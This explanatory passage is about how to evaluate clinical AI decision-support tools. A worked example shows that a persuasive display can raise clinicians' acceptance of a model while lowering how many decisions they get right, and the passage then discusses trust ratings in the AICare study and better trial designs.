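Suppose a model is right about 80 patients in 100. With a smooth, persuasive display, clinicians accept 76 of the 80 correct predictions and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. With a more demanding display, they accept 70 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones. Acceptance is higher with the persuasive display (94% versus 75%), and satisfaction probably is too. But clinicians make the right decision, accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one, for 78 patients with the persuasive display (76 + 2) and 85 with the demanding one (70 + 15).

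The AICare results show that different measures of clinicians' opinions can conflict. Senior clinicians rated the system's features as less useful on average than juniors did (76 compared with 85 out of 100) but reported slightly more trust in the system (5.4 compared with 4.9 out of 7). With nine seniors and seven juniors, these differences could be due to chance, but a researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the system suited seniors better, despite their lower usefulness ratings.

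A better study would record the clinician's first answer, the model's prediction and the final answer, and report the results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. This is impossible for many treatment decisions, such as those in sepsis, because nobody knows which plan was right for a given patient. For these decisions, researchers would have to randomise who sees the display and compare patients' outcomes, as the Colorado trial did with children's hospital visits.
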